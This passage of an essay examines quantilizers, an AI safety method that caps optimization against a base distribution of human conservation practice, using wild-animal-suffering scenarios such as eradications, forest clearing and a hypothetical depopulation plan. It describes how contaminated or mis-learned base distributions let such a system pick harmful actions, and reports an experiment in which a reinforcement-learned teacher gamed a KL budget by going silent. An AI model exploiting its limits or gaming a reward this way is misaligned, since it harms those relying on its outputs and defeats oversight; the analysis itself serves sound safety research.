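If Delon and Purves are right, a quantilizer that never releases a gene drive gives up very little, because nobody has good reason to expect a benefit from one. It could still take many of the actions they accept, such as freeing a deer from a fence. They also recommend adaptive management, in which conservationists try something on a small scale, watch what happens and adjust their plans. Managers already work this way, so D includes it.

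But Delon and Purves object to large changes with unpredictable effects, while the quantilizer's cap applies to rare actions of any size. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose a new mange treatment on one small island, even though Delon and Purves would probably not object to it. It could readily join a campaign to clear a parasite from half a continent. Their argument also casts doubt on the suffering score. If nobody can predict how large actions affect suffering, the score ranks those actions almost at random, and picking from the top of the ranking is hardly better than imitation.

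Someone who accepts Delon and Purves's argument and cares only about suffering has little reason to oppose destroying an ecosystem, because they can't tell whether that would raise or lower suffering. Delon and Purves can still oppose it for other reasons, since they take seriously the value of species and wildness, and the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But a suffering score leaves these reasons out. Unpredictability alone wouldn't stop a maximizer from choosing the depopulation plan, because uncertainty about side effects counts much more against a vaccine than against emptying a valley of animals.

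*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) defends intervention more directly, arguing that acting on incomplete knowledge is justifiable when the benefit to animals is large and the ecological risk is relatively small. According to Faunalytics, the paper makes two deductions from an intervention's expected benefit. One is for disturbing the ecosystem, because disturbance tends to favour species that breed fast and die young. The other is for damage that is hard to reverse, such as an extinction, because future attempts to improve animals' lives may need what was lost.

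The paper suggests, among other things, treating mange, starting in cities and farmland, and removing parasites whose ecological role other species could fill, such as warble flies, which burrow into their hosts' skin. It also rejects the argument that past failures show intervention to be hopeless. People carried out those projects for economic or conservation purposes, when ecology was a younger science, so the failures are weak evidence about projects designed for animal welfare.

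Judging actions by disturbance and reversibility would treat a new mange treatment more fairly than judging them by rarity, and would still count heavily against emptying a valley. But someone has to estimate the disturbance, and a maximizer would tend to find plans whose damage the estimate misses. Rarity is a cruder test, but nobody needs to forecast an ecosystem to apply it. A designer could use both by deducting for disturbance and irreversibility in the score and then quantilizing. This would move gentle, reversible actions up the ranking, but the quantilizer still couldn't take any of them more often than D(a)/q.

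### Adding new actions to the base distribution

If good interventions lack precedent, designers could add them to the base distribution. The quickest way is to ask experts what they would do and mix their proposals with the record of human practice. Suppose the experts' proposals make up 10% of the new base distribution, and 5% of those proposals are for a new mange treatment. The treatment then has a base probability of 0.5%, and a quantilizer with q = 10% can choose it up to 5% of the time instead of never.

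A change that makes helpful new proposals more likely to be chosen does the same for every other proposal, including harmful ones. In the invented reserve from the earlier sections, managers would sterilize nearly all the animals one time in a thousand. If one expert proposal in a hundred is for the same plan, its base probability rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. At q = 10%, the quantilizer's chance of choosing it rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the plan's hidden harm is 3,000, the average hidden harm rises from 30 to 57.

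Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how good the new treatment is. If the treatment has no hidden cost and the experts' remaining proposals score too low for the quantilizer to select, the treatment would need to score more than about 410 for the wider base to beat the old one on average total value. The fox vaccine scored 40, so the new treatment would have to score roughly ten times as high to make up for one bad proposal in a hundred.

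An estimate of one bad proposal in a hundred may be too low if the experts specialize in wild animal suffering. Brian Tomasik, one of the best-known writers on the subject, has an essay titled *Habitat loss, not preservation, generally reduces wild-animal suffering*. Designers could ask only conventional conservationists, but they would then lose many of the new welfare ideas they wanted to add.

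Proposals also aren't subject to the obstacles that stop many bad ideas in practice. A manager who carries out a plan has to get permission, find money and face the neighbours afterwards, but an expert can suggest a gene drive without doing any of this. Mixing proposals into the base distribution therefore weakens one of the main reasons for trusting it.

Pilot projects are a better source because someone has carried them out and other people can see the results. Sterile flies became standard practice this way. American entomologists tested them on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954, before the large campaigns on the mainland. Faunalytics reports that the 2026 paper similarly suggests testing riskier interventions on islands and in fenced reserves.

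However, a pilot is a precedent only for something of about the same size. Treating fifty animals on an island is a different action from treating every animal in a mountain range, and success on the island may not carry over. Delon and Purves make this point about rodents living high on an isolated mountain, where an experiment carries less ecological risk. If many such places were connected, the effects would become hard to predict again. Designers who count a small pilot as precedent for a huge programme would let the quantilizer take an action nobody has tried.

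People, not the quantilizer, also have to choose the pilots. Suppose designers replaced the base distribution after each round with the quantilizer's own choices. At q = 10%, a top-scoring depopulation plan that began at 0.1% would rise to 1% in the first round, 10% in the second and 100% in the third. Every round would stay within the tenfold cap, but by the end the cap would no longer be based on human practice.

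A quantilizer can still help develop new interventions without changing its base distribution. Managers already pay for research and run small trials, so these actions are in D, and a score that counts later benefits could rank them highly. The system might fund a trial of a mange treatment that it would almost never use on a large scale. If the trial went well, people could adopt the treatment, which would make the quantilizer more likely to choose it too.

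This is slow, and advocates can reasonably object to the delay. Twelve years passed between the test on Curaçao and the eradication of the screwworm from the United States, and maggots kept eating animals alive during that time.

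## The objection that human practice already removes animals on a large scale

The case for a quantilizer assumes that people rarely do what its designers fear. But people kill wild animals in huge numbers, often to protect crops, livestock or property and sometimes to protect other species. They also clear millions of hectares of forest every year. If the base distribution includes these actions and the suffering score ranks them highly, a quantilizer will choose them up to 1/q times as often as people do.

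### Animals that conservationists kill

Conservationists have been removing whole populations of animals from islands for more than a century. People brought rats, cats and goats to the islands by ship, and these animals eat the plants, eggs and chicks of species that evolved without them. Conservationists therefore try to kill every one of the introduced animals. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, almost all of them against mammals. Of the 1,227 attempts that were finished and not followed by reinvasion, 1,081 (88%) succeeded.

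Just over half of the eradication attempts targeted rats, and nearly all the successful ones used poison. Most were small, with a median area of about ten hectares. Conservationists have since moved to larger islands, including inhabited ones, so the area they treat each year has kept growing even though the number of attempts peaked in the mid-2000s. Spatz and colleagues call eradication "effective and routine", which weakens the hope that a quantilizer will seldom remove animals.

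The New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026) sets out a plan to eradicate possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat nationwide by 2050, and adds feral cats to the list. Until better tools arrive, people are keeping predator numbers down by repeatedly killing them on more than 1.8 million hectares of public conservation land, as well as on council and private land. The department's *Wellington Te Whanganui-a-Tara to lead next phase of Predator Free 2050* (2026) reports that the next phase includes an operation across 18,500 hectares of the capital, and that there are more than 9,000 community trapping projects nationwide.

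The programme is popular. About 29% of New Zealanders have trapped an introduced predator, and Gulf News' *New Zealand unveils plan to eradicate feral cats after years of pussyfooting* reports that more than 90% of nearly 3,400 public submissions supported stronger management of feral cats. The New Zealand Department of Conservation estimates that introduced predators kill 25 million native birds a year.

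In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The yearly kill would be less than half of one percent of all barred owls. Barred owls spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century and are now driving out the smaller spotted owl. Sandler and Palmer note that conservationists also kill grey squirrels in Britain and foxes in Australia, and that the methods sometimes cause significant suffering.

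These programmes remove one or a few species so that others can recover. None is a plan to depopulate the land, which may end up with more animals than before. On Wellington's Miramar Peninsula, the number of native birds rose by 136% after people removed the predators. LiveNews.co.nz's *Pukunui population up 52 percent thanks to feral cat control* (2026) reports that the population of a critically endangered shorebird rose from 105 to about 160 in a year after an aerial operation against predators.

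A suffering score might rank an eradication quite low, because the usual poisons take several days to kill a rat and the island then fills with birds that go hungry, fall ill and lose many of their chicks. Replanting woodland scored below zero in the invented reserve for the same reason. Conservationists routinely kill animals, but they rarely try to empty an ecosystem, and the case for the quantilizer depends only on such attempts being rare.

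### Killing and clearing for other reasons

Wildlife Services, a US Department of Agriculture programme, deals with wild animals that eat crops, attack livestock or endanger aircraft. USDA APHIS, the agency that runs it, reports that the programme encountered about 28.1 million animals in the 2025 fiscal year, drove off 25.2 million of them unharmed and killed about 2.83 million.

Invasive species made up 87% of the animals killed, but much of that killing had little to do with conservation. Torella (2025), in *The US government's war on wildlife explained in 3 charts*, reports that in 2024 Wildlife Services killed over 1.2 million starlings, a species that came to North America from Europe. The birds eat livestock feed, and the programme often kills them with a poison that damages their hearts and kidneys and takes hours to work. Only about 15% of the programme's 2025 budget went to protecting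 natural resources, including threatened species. The rest went to farming, property, and human health and safety.

The other 13% were native animals. The Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026) reports 375,616 of them, including 61,266 coyotes, 23,421 beavers and 324 gray wolves. The center campaigns against the programme, but its figure and the government's count of invasive animals add up to the official total. The center also reports more than 2,458 unintended deaths, including 518 river otters.

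Some governments try to reduce a native species across a whole state. Idaho had more than 1,650 wolves in 2020 and an estimated 1,129 in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho officials say state's wolf population dropped by about 100 wolves*. State officials say they caused the decline deliberately, through hunting and trapping, and want to reduce the population to about 500. People had already poisoned and trapped wolves to extinction in the region by the 1930s, and the federal government did not reintroduce them until the 1990s.

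Australia's campaign against rabbits is probably the closest any government has come to carrying out a depopulation plan. European rabbits had stripped the pasture that sheep needed, along with many native plants. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes swelling, blindness and usually death within about two weeks. It killed more than 99% of infected rabbits at first, and by common estimates the population fell from about 600 million to 100 million in two years. Rabbits then evolved resistance while the virus became milder. A second virus escaped from an island trial in 1995. Australian authorities released it deliberately in 1996 and released a new strain in 2017.

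Even this removed only one species, whereas clearing land affects nearly everything that lives there. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO, 2025) estimates that people cleared 10.9 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, roughly the area of Guatemala. New forest elsewhere offset part of this, leaving a net loss of 4.12 million hectares a year. Carbon Brief's *UN report: five charts showing how global deforestation is declining* puts the total area cleared since 1990 at about 489 million hectares, 88% of it in the tropics.

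Farming is the main cause. An earlier FAO satellite survey attributed almost 90% of deforestation between 2000 and 2018 to crops and grazing. Farmers also plough up grassland and savanna, which doesn't count as deforestation. Satellite maps that Peter Potapov and colleagues published in 2022 show that the world's cropland grew by 9% between 2003 and 2019, and about half of the new fields replaced natural vegetation.

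So it matters a great deal whose actions the base distribution includes. The proposal samples from "conservationists and land managers", but a land manager could be an ecologist on a reserve or a rancher at the edge of the Amazon. Reserve staff occasionally clear vegetation, for instance when they fell planted conifers to restore a bog, but they hardly ever turn a living forest into a field, which is an ordinary business decision among land managers as a whole.

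### Whether clearing land reduces suffering

The quantilizer would favour clearing only if the suffering score ranked it highly, and some writers on wild animal suffering think an accurate score might. Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, criticizes animal advocates for defending wilderness "in spite of the immense amounts of animal suffering it contains". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog sets out a fuller argument in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*.

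Like *Against Nature*, the essay starts from the view that most wild lives are bad, so fewer of them would be better. It concentrates on arthropods, such as insects, spiders and shrimp, because they make up nearly all animals. Bentham's Bulldog argues that environmental damage need not make each remaining life worse, because populations already grow until food runs short. An insect that starves because people cleared its habitat might otherwise have starved a few weeks later. The number of animals then matters most, and people seem to be reducing it. Some studies report that insect populations have fallen by more than 75%.

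The long run is harder to judge, as Bentham's Bulldog admits. Small animals that breed fast recover best after a mass extinction and do well in dangerous environments, and a warmer planet could support more insects. But the essay also cites fossil evidence that damaged ecosystems recover very slowly. Plankton communities remained unstable for 1.8 million years after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and the number of plankton species took about 10 million years to recover.

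The blogger guesses that this loss of productivity outweighs the advantage to fast breeders, but the evidence is thin. It includes a ranking of habitats by number of arthropods that the blogger got from ChatGPT. A reader also pointed out that the essay said each dollar donated to charity prevented a trillion years of insect life, when in the blogger's own calculation that figure was for each human life saved.

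Other readers objected to more basic steps. Biodiversity is the variety of species rather than the number of animals, so a forest could lose many rare species and still hold as many insects as before. One commenter asked what evidence there was that most of these lives are worse than not existing. Another thought nematodes, tiny worms in the soil, matter more than insects because there are so many of them. Cold soils hold more nematodes than warm ones, so on that view global warming would reduce the number of animals. The conclusion depends heavily on which creatures the score includes.

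Farmland also holds plenty of animals. Crops feed aphids and caterpillars, and the soil under a pasture can be full of worms, mites and springtails. Fertilizer and irrigation can make a field more productive than the vegetation it replaced. Potapov and colleagues found that plant growth on the world's cropland rose by 25% while its area grew by 9%. Harvesting takes away much of this food and pesticides kill many of the insects, so farming could raise or lower the total number of animals. A forest surely loses most of its animals when it becomes a car park, but it might not when it becomes a soybean field.

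Clearing habitat also causes suffering directly, as animals burn, starve or crowd into whatever habitat remains. Reducing Suffering quotes the wildlife biologist Brian Czech, who considers habitat destruction the most important source of wild animal suffering. If the aim is to reduce suffering over centuries, this direct suffering counts for less than the effect on later generations, but a score that covers only the next few years could reverse the ranking.

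A score for wild animal suffering would also leave out the farmed animals that often replace the wild ones. The suffering of cattle on pasture that used to be forest doesn't count towards U, and neither does that of chickens and pigs fed soybeans from cleared land. Clearing land could therefore rank near the top while increasing total animal suffering.

For the quantilizer, the dispute is about how high clearing ranks. If the score is based on a forecast that farmland holds more insects than forest, clearing ranks at the bottom and the quantilizer never chooses it, however often farmers do it. If the forecast is that farmland holds far fewer, clearing ranks at the top. Nobody knows which forecast is right, and the designers may not know which one their system will make.

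### How a small share of unwanted actions grows

The base distribution D is contaminated if it includes actions the designers would not endorse. Let ε be the total probability of those actions under D, and suppose they score higher than every other action.

If ε is smaller than q, the quantilizer keeps all the unwanted actions and fills the rest of its share with better ones. Each kept action has its probability divided by q, so the unwanted actions make up ε/q of all choices. If ε is equal to or larger than q, the quantilizer reaches its limit before it gets past the unwanted actions, and it never chooses anything else. In one formula:

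share of choices that are unwanted = the smaller of 1 and ε/q

With ε = 0.5%, unwanted actions make up 5% of choices at q = 10%, half at q = 1%, and all at q = 0.5%. The next table compares three possible sources for D. The values of ε are invented.

| Source of the base distribution | ε | q = 10% | q = 1% | q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve managers only | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Reserve managers and some other landowners | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
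| All landowners in a farming region | 5% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Unwanted actions reach a share of ε/q whenever all of them lie above the cut, even if some good actions score higher. If some unwanted actions fall below the cut, the share is smaller, so ε/q is the most that contamination can contribute under any score. A score that rewards removing animals could easily bring the share up to that level.

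The forest figures give a rough idea of how large ε might be. Suppose the designers built D by picking a random hectare of the world's forest and recording what people did with it in a given year. Using FAO's total of 4.14 billion hectares, people would have cleared the chosen hectare about one time in 380, which makes ε about 0.26%. If clearing scored highest, the quantilizer would choose it 2.6% of the time at q = 10% and 26% of the time at q = 1%. Counting over ten years instead of one would raise ε to about 2.6%, and the quantilizer would then always clear the forest at q = 1%. How to count actions is open to dispute, but clearing is far more common than one in a million by either count.

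Taylor's guarantee still holds in all these cases. If clearing a forest has a hidden cost of 3,000 and people do it 0.5% of the time, their average hidden cost from clearing is 15. A quantilizer with q = 1% clears forests half the time, so its average is 1,500, which is a hundred times as much and the most the bound allows.

Designers can also use the formula to work out how rare unwanted actions must be in the base distribution. They need ε to be below 0.01%, or one action in 10,000, to keep unwanted actions below 1% of choices at q = 1%. A profession's reputation mostly reflects its common actions, so people can respect a profession in which one member in a thousand does something terrible. At q = 1%, that rate is too high for a quantilizer to sample from the profession, because it needs a source that is reliable even in its rarest actions.

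### Filtering out the unwanted actions

The obvious reply is that designers could delete every case of forest clearing from the record of human practice before the quantilizer samples from it, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. If they deleted 0.5% of the distribution, the cap on every other action would rise by only about 0.5% of its old value, so the rest of the guarantee would barely change.

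Even a filter that caught only nine-tenths of the unwanted actions would cut ε from 0.5% to about 0.05%, and the unwanted share at q = 1% from half of all choices to about 5%. Filtering human practice is also far easier than filtering every plan a maximizer could invent. Marklund and colleagues worry that a designer can't list all the possible failures beforehand, but people have already carried out the actions in D, so a reviewer can look at them.

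Checking enough actions is harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is unwanted, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find no unwanted ones. Spatz and colleagues' entire record of island eradications covers nearly 150 years and contains only 1,550 eradications.

The reviewer also needs to know what counts as bad. A quantilizer was attractive partly because nobody had to write down everything that matters about an ecosystem. A filter requires writing some of it down, and simple rules tend to reject some acceptable plans and allow some bad ones.

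| Rule for deleting actions | What it would still allow | What it would also delete |
|---|---|---|
| Never kill wild animals | Sterilizing nearly every animal in a reserve | Poisoning rats to save seabirds |
| Never remove a whole population | Clearing nine-tenths of a forest | Removing feral goats from an island |
| Never kill native species | Poisoning starlings that eat cattle feed | Shooting barred owls, if they count as native in the west |
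| Never clear wild vegetation | Releasing a lethal virus | Felling wild pines that have spread over native grassland |

The barred owl is native to North America but new to the Pacific coast, and trees that settlers planted may have helped it cross the Great Plains. Whether it counts as "native" depends on how much weight someone gives to a species' historical range and to the human role in its spread. A programmer who writes "native" into a filter has to make that judgment, though the rule may not show it.

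Designers could write a more detailed rule that deletes only actions leaving an ecosystem with far fewer animals overall. This would permit rat eradications and block most forest clearing. But someone would have to forecast how many animals each action would leave, and the dispute over insects on farmland shows how uncertain such forecasts are. The rule would also block a large contraception programme for overcrowded deer, which many welfare advocates would welcome.

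People disagree about whether island eradications are bad, so better wording can't solve the problem they raise. Many conservationists consider them some of the field's best work. Supporters of compassionate conservation disagree among themselves. Sandler and Palmer describe a mild version that requires only the least painful effective method, such as a trap that kills quickly instead of a slow poison, and critics reply that conservationists have long done this. A stronger version rejects all killing of animals for conservation.

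The value of ε therefore depends on who is judging. Suppose D contains a 0.1% chance of clearing a forest and a 2% chance of a lethal eradication, and both score above the cut at q = 10%. A conventional conservationist would object to 1% of the quantilizer's choices, while a strong supporter of compassionate conservation would object to 21%. They could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the base distribution was contaminated.

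A filter that kept only what people do for the sake of conservation would remove the ranchers, the starling poisoners and most of Wildlife Services' budget without any need to judge individual actions. But it would also remove the best precedents for welfare interventions, because governments vaccinate foxes mainly to protect people and release sterile screwworm flies mainly to protect cattle. It would still allow rat poison used for conservation.

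Filtering can still help, because it requires only a yes or no on each action, not a complete account of what ecosystems are worth. People with very different values could agree to exclude the conversion of rainforest to pasture, and sampling from reserve managers instead of all landowners would remove most such cases in one step. But filtering makes the method less neutral. The original bound applied to each person's own idea of hidden cost, but after filtering, the designers' opinions help decide which parts of human practice the system can draw on.

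Leaving out every contested action would not restore that neutrality. Deleting all lethal predator control, for example, would exclude the kind of operation that preceded the shorebird's recovery in New Zealand. In the Department of Conservation release that LiveNews.co.nz republished, the department's local operations manager said earlier years had brought some small gains but, more often, "devastating losses".

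## The objection that the base distribution cannot be pinned down

Every example so far starts from probabilities for what human managers would do, nearly all of them invented. Someone building a quantilizer would need real ones. *Embedded Agency* asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" and leaves the question open.

Designers first have to decide what counts as human practice, and a system then has to learn that practice from incomplete data. A mistake at either stage weakens the protection even if the quantilizer works perfectly, because the quantilizer can only limit actions relative to the distribution it has.

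### Whose practice, and counted how

Suppose, as an invented example, that the land managers of one region finished 1,000 projects last year, spent $10 million and worked on 100,000 hectares. Two large projects, which were cheap per hectare, cleared land of nearly all its animals. Together they covered 5,000 hectares and cost $100,000.

| Action, highest score first | Share of projects | Share of spending | Share of hectares |
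|---|---|---|---|
| Clear land of nearly all its animals | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Vaccinate foxes | 4.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Give contraceptives to deer | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Mend fences and dig ponds | 55% | 40% | 15% |
| Replant woodland | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| *Quantilizer's chance of clearing land, q = 5%* | *4%* | *20%* | *100%* |

All three columns describe the same year accurately. If the designers count by project, the quantilizer vaccinates foxes 96% of the time. If they count by hectare, clearing land fills the whole top 5%, so the quantilizer always clears land.

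Counting by animals affected could give yet another answer. Spraying one field for caterpillars may affect more animals than every deer and fox project in the region, so the result would depend on whether the count includes insects.

A project can be almost any size, which makes counting projects difficult to justify, even though it seems natural if the system will be choosing projects. A government that releases a virus against rabbits across a continent and a warden who puts up a nest box would each add one project to the count. The count also depends on how officials record the work. If they had issued 25 permits for each of the two clearances and recorded every permit as a project, clearing land would have made up almost 5% of projects instead of 0.2%. Counting hectares avoids this problem but gives the most weight to whoever works on the largest scale, often a rancher or a forestry company.

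Taylor's guarantee can't settle the matter because it holds for all three columns. The human average it starts from changes with the weighting.

The base distribution also depends on the period sampled. Records from the northern Rockies in the 1930s would show people wiping out the last wolves, while records from the 1990s would show the government bringing wolves back. Recent practice is probably a better guide, but using only recent years leaves fewer records.

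The same thing happens when designers try to match the situation more closely. The manager of a small wooded reserve with too many deer would like to know what other managers do in that position. If the designers find 40 such cases and none involved depopulation, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at a 95% confidence level. A broader search would find more cases, but from places less like this one. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them.

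A defender of quantilizers can reply that the choice of weighting often won't matter. If depopulation is extremely rare whether we count projects, spending or hectares, the quantilizer will seldom choose it. The choice matters when a harmful, high-scoring action is rare by one measure and fairly common by another. Clearing land could easily be such an action, since a few landowners can clear a very large area.

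### What the records leave out

Conservation Evidence, a project at the University of Cambridge, is an obvious place to look for records, but it doesn't show how often managers take each action. It collects studies that measure the effects of conservation actions and summarizes them by action. Researchers tend to study actions that are new or disputed, so an action with thirty studies may be less common than one with none.

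In 2021 Alec Christie and colleagues reported that the database's studies of birds and amphibians were heavily concentrated in Western Europe and North America, and that some orders of animals had no studies. People are also more likely to publish results from projects that worked than from projects that failed.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Conservation Measures Partnership have a standard classification of conservation actions, which could at least provide the list of options. But it doesn't record how often people take each kind of action, and its categories are broad. One covers the control of invasive or problematic species, which could include trapping a few rats near a seabird colony or poisoning every rat on an island. If the quantilizer drew that category, someone would still have to choose between the two, and the cap wouldn't apply to that choice.

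Neither source covers most routine management. Wardens check fences, cut back brambles and decide to leave a pond alone, but hardly anyone writes papers about this work. Large eradications are much better documented, as Spatz and colleagues' count shows. Suppose managers make 1,000 decisions, one of which is an eradication. If the record includes the eradication but only nine of the other decisions, the eradication's share rises from 0.1% to 10%. Some harmful actions are also missing from the record, since a landowner who illegally poisons birds of prey is unlikely to report it.

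AI could fill some of these gaps. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, suggest using language models to search studies in other languages and reports published outside academic journals. They note that languages other than English tend to dominate in the areas of most conservation concern. But a search can't find decisions that nobody wrote down. To record those, designers could ask a random sample of managers to keep diaries. This would cover routine work much better, but it would take a great many diaries to measure the rare actions that matter most for a quantilizer.

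### Why a good imitator can still depart from human practice

Even with good records, the system has to predict what managers would do in unrecorded situations. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong even with an ideal predictor.

They consider an AI system that seeks reward while staying close, as measured by KL divergence, to a model of trusted people. The model is a Bayesian imitator. It starts with many hypotheses about how people behave, gives more weight to those that predict the data well, and averages their predictions. The argument has four steps:

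1. In a new situation, hypotheses that fit all the past data may disagree. The imitator can't tell which is right, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never actually take.
2. A reward-seeking system can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Plans that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short computer program can specify them. "Search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction, even if following it is hard.
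4. A good predictor favours simple explanations, so it is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Suppose a disease new to science reaches the deer in a reserve. Under one hypothesis, managers would treat the sick animals, while under another, they treat familiar diseases but would kill every deer if a new one appeared. Both hypotheses fit the past records equally well, so if the imitator gave the second one 1% of the weight at the start, it still does, even if no real manager would kill the herd. If killing the herd has the highest score, a quantilizer using this imitator would do so 10% of the time at q = 10% and every time at q = 1%.

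Cohen and colleagues' main theorem makes this precise. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that people will pursue the score. If specifying the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Past data can't reduce that ratio, because both hypotheses predicted the data equally well.

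More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also show that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to people. Suppose people never sterilize a reserve, but the imitator assigns this a probability of one in a thousand, and the AI system does it at that rate. The system matches the imitator exactly, and the imitator's predictions of people are almost perfect. But the KL divergence from the system to people is infinite, because the system sometimes does something people never do.

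#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. Mixtral played a student, and a system they trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply earned half the maximum. A fixed KL budget for the whole conversation limited how far the teacher could depart from Mixtral's predictions.

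With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher used much of the budget to become silent and very little to stay silent. With a budget of 10, it did the same less reliably. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the untrained Mixtral a better teacher than the budget-20 version 89% of the time and than the budget-10 version 85% of the time.

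A budget of 10 lets the teacher always do something that Mixtral would do one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly said nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Mixtral therefore seems to have overestimated how often people behave this way, and the training exploited the error.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test whether high-reward plans are generally simple, and that today's systems were too weak to show the full failure the theory predicts.

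#### What this means for a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues call quantilization a closely related approach, and the first step of their argument applies directly to it. If M(a) is the learned model's probability for an action and D(a) is the probability that managers would actually take it, the quantilizer caps the action's probability at M(a)/q, not D(a)/q. If managers would never kill the herd, D(a)/q is zero for that action, but M(a)/q may not be. The base distribution can therefore be contaminated even when no manager has done anything wrong.

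The theorem is less worrying for a single draw from a quantilizer. At q = 1%, the quantilizer can multiply a probability by at most 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the harmful hypothesis takes 50 extra bits to specify, the theorem guarantees it only about one part in a quadrillion of the weight of the hypothesis it copies. Multiplying that by 100 still leaves a negligible chance.

But the theorem gives a minimum for an ideal predictor. A real model trained on patchy records could give harmful actions a far higher probability than that, as Mixtral apparently did with silence. So a designer can't infer the risk from the theorem and has to measure how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. No one appears to have extended the result to quantilizers.

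Like a KL limit, a quantilizer at least rules out any action with zero probability under the model. Cohen and colleagues show that other limits can be much worse. If designers allowed the system to move 10% of the total probability to any action, it could move that entire 10% to the depopulation plan, even if the model correctly predicted that managers would never choose that plan.

### Language models as advisers and as base distributions

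Language models have already learned from a huge amount of writing about conservation, but they can present false claims as fact, so they are an imperfect shortcut. Reynolds and colleagues, a panel of 27 conservation scientists and AI specialists, narrowed 104 ideas for using AI down to 21. One was a language model that advises managers by combining evidence about their options with data on a particular site. For that reason, the panel considered it essential that human experts check the adviser's answers during training and that the model draw on carefully selected evidence.

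They also warned that data on species are very unevenly distributed. There is more information about Amazonian birds, for instance, than about Antarctic bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies on the seabed. If developers train new models on the output of biased ones, understudied species may become even less visible. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, but a more capable model trained on the same records still lacks information about these species.

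Giving good advice also differs from serving as a base distribution. A good adviser recommends the best-supported option every time, whereas a base distribution needs to reflect how often managers choose each option, including the poor ones.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, describes a simple way to sample plans from a language model. A user tells the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task and asks how it would do so. The user repeats this many times and keeps the best plan. Taking the best of 100 plans is roughly like using a quantilizer with q = 1%, and it takes about 100 times as much computing as asking once.

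The post's author doubts that this makes language models much more useful for safety. The model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for a more capable person or drawing more samples raises the chance of a better plan, but also the chance that the model will imitate something dangerous, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a human expert. One commenter thought the bigger problem was that the training data might not be safe to begin with.

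Another problem is that people write about conservation ideas they never carry out. A language model's training data can include philosophical arguments for emptying ecosystems as well as wardens' reports, and nothing ensures that the data's ratio of proposals to completed projects matches the real one.

Developers also change the model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Cohen and colleagues note that the leading language models have gone through reinforcement learning, so their answers partly reflect what the developers rewarded. Designers could train a model without this extra step to predict managers' diaries, but they would first have to obtain the diaries.

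### When the predictor is too accurate

A very accurate model causes a different problem. Suppose it has enough information about a manager and her reserve to predict with 99.99% confidence that she will burn undergrowth this week. A quantilizer with q = 1% will then choose burning at least 99% of the time, however the actions are scored, because the base distribution contains almost nothing else. The remaining 0.01% may reflect the model's errors more than anything she might do.

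The designers could predict a randomly chosen manager instead of this one. This gives the quantilizer more options, but some will come from people who don't know the site. They could also keep the same manager and vary her circumstances slightly, for example by changing the order in which she hears the options or what she was thinking about beforehand. People often leave a plan untried because it never occurred to them rather than because they rejected it, so small changes like these could reveal other plans she would find acceptable.

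However, the changes must not affect whether the plan is a good idea. Imagining slightly warmer weather might be harmless when she is choosing where to put a fence but dangerous when she is deciding whether to start a fire. The designers would have to decide how much variation to allow, so they would still have to choose a reference class even with a perfect predictor.

### Giving every action the same probability

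Designers who can't agree on whose practice to use might give every action the same probability because this looks neutral, but it would remove most of the protection. The probability of mass sterilization, one of the ten actions in the invented reserve, would rise from 0.1% to 10%, and a quantilizer with q = 10% would choose it every time. The result would also depend on how the designers wrote the list. If they listed sterilization by injection, dart and bait as separate actions, sterilization would make up three of twelve entries.

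Critics argue more generally that a quantilizer with a uniform base is much like a maximizer that can use only log2(1/q) bits to specify its plan. If a plan takes n bits to write down, about one in 2^n random plans will be equivalent to it, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n does roughly as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, if a computer generates a numbered list of random plans, one from the top fraction q will probably appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. A maximizer can specify that plan by its number, which takes about log2(1/q) bits. The two systems therefore perform equally well, give or take a fixed number of bits.

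If the base distribution is uniform, q = 1% gives the quantilizer an allowance of only 6.6 bits, which is too few to find a useful plan because nearly all random plans are useless. Sending random signals to a drone's motors, for example, will almost never vaccinate a fox. If a vaccination programme takes 1,000 bits to specify, the designers would have to set q near 2^−1,000 to get one, and the same allowance would cover any sterilization programme of similar length. A quantilizer with a uniform base is therefore useless unless its allowance is large enough to produce useful plans, and then it is about as dangerous as a maximizer.

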